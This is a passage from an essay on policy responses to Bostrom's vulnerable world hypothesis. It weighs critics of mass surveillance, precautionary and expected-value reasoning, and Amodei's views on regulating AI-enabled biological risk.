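Other writers whom Ćirković lists as critics of Bostrom's proposals say less about surveillance. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, warns that treating dangers to humanity as matters of national security could make those dangers worse. He would put the survival of humankind first, and he names mutual restraint and resilience among the means of protecting it. His approach is more an alternative to Bostrom's proposals than a rebuttal of them, and Hobson and Corry suspect that it would extend the habits of national security to the whole planet.

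Manheim (2020) argues in *The fragile world hypothesis* that the growing complexity of technology and society may make them so fragile that collapse becomes inevitable. If he is right, monitoring individuals would not address a large danger, because a fragile system can fail even when no one intends harm.

*In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability* (Liedo and Rueda, 2021) is about enhancing human beings through technology and mentions Bostrom's hypothesis only in a footnote. Liedo and Rueda argue that total invulnerability is an impossible ideal, that reducing some vulnerabilities may create others, and that much of what people value depends on their needing one another. Applied to surveillance, their argument is a reason not to demand near-perfect prevention no matter what must be given up for it, though it doesn't establish how much risk to accept.

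Ćirković himself objects that surveillance may enlarge the residual, which would create a vicious circle if governments responded with still more surveillance. How much this matters depends on how well the system works. If it stops 99 per cent of attackers, 80 of the 8,000 get through. Even if repression made the residual ten times as large, only 800 would get through, far fewer than with no surveillance. But a system that stops half of all attackers is useless if it also doubles their number. The worst case might be an effective system that later collapses, leaving a much larger residual unmonitored.

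He proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that researchers can steer away from the dangerous ones. He says a good mechanic knows which parts of a car tend to fail instead of monitoring every part. A map might make mass surveillance unnecessary if it showed that only a few lines of research were dangerous. The map would also help an attacker, so someone would have to decide who could read it.

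### Acting before the question is settled

Governments have to decide what to do while the size of the danger is still in dispute. One approach is to compare expected values. Righetti's median estimate for today is 2,000 deaths a year from epidemics started by lone attackers. If a safeguard cost $1 billion a year and prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save 200 lives, worth $2 billion at the value used above. At the bottom of his range, 146 deaths a year, the same safeguard would save about 15 lives, worth about $150 million. Whether it is worth having therefore depends on which estimate a government chooses.

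A precautionary approach allows governments to act against a danger whose probability nobody can measure. The governments that signed the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. But surveillance could also cause serious and irreversible damage, so a precautionary rule can justify both building the Panopticon and forbidding it. Limiting the rule to "cost-effective" measures avoids this contradiction only by bringing back the comparison of costs and benefits.

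Others want proof of danger before they accept any restriction. Requiring proof protects people from expensive rules against imaginary threats, and Amodei has some sympathy with that concern. He notes that regulation can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and might be right, and that rules often backfire. But conclusive proof that AI can help someone kill a million people might come only from such an attack.

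Amodei sets one standard for his own company and another for the law. He thinks a credible risk is enough reason for Anthropic to act. It added its filter for biological weapons in mid-2025, when tests suggested that its models were approaching a dangerous level, without waiting for an attack. He would have the law start by requiring the leading developers to disclose what they find when they test and monitor their models. If the evidence pointed to a specific danger, legislators could write a rule aimed at it, and very strong evidence would justify strong rules. He adds that people looking for evidence must be honest enough to recognize a lack of danger too. He thinks the time for a targeted law on biological weapons may be close.

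Part of his reasoning is political. He thinks extreme measures adopted without good evidence provoke a backlash, and that rules which waste companies' time without making anyone safer would discredit better ones.

This plan works only if evidence arrives before the disaster and legislators respond in time, and Bostrom doubts both. He thinks protection may be needed very soon after a danger becomes obvious, or even before. During the Cold War, both sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

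Laboratory trials and test orders for DNA can provide some evidence without a disaster. A legislature could save time by passing a strict rule now and having it take effect only if a specified test gives a specified result, such as Righetti's gain of ten percentage points. Someone would have to keep running the test, and it would miss any danger that nobody had thought to test for.

Governments can prepare for unforeseen dangers by investing in protection that helps whatever the cause, such as disease monitoring and better air filtration. They can also favour measures that are easy to undo. A parliament can repeal a DNA-screening law that turns out to be unnecessary, but abolishing the Panopticon would be much harder because everyone who campaigned against it would be monitored through their tag.
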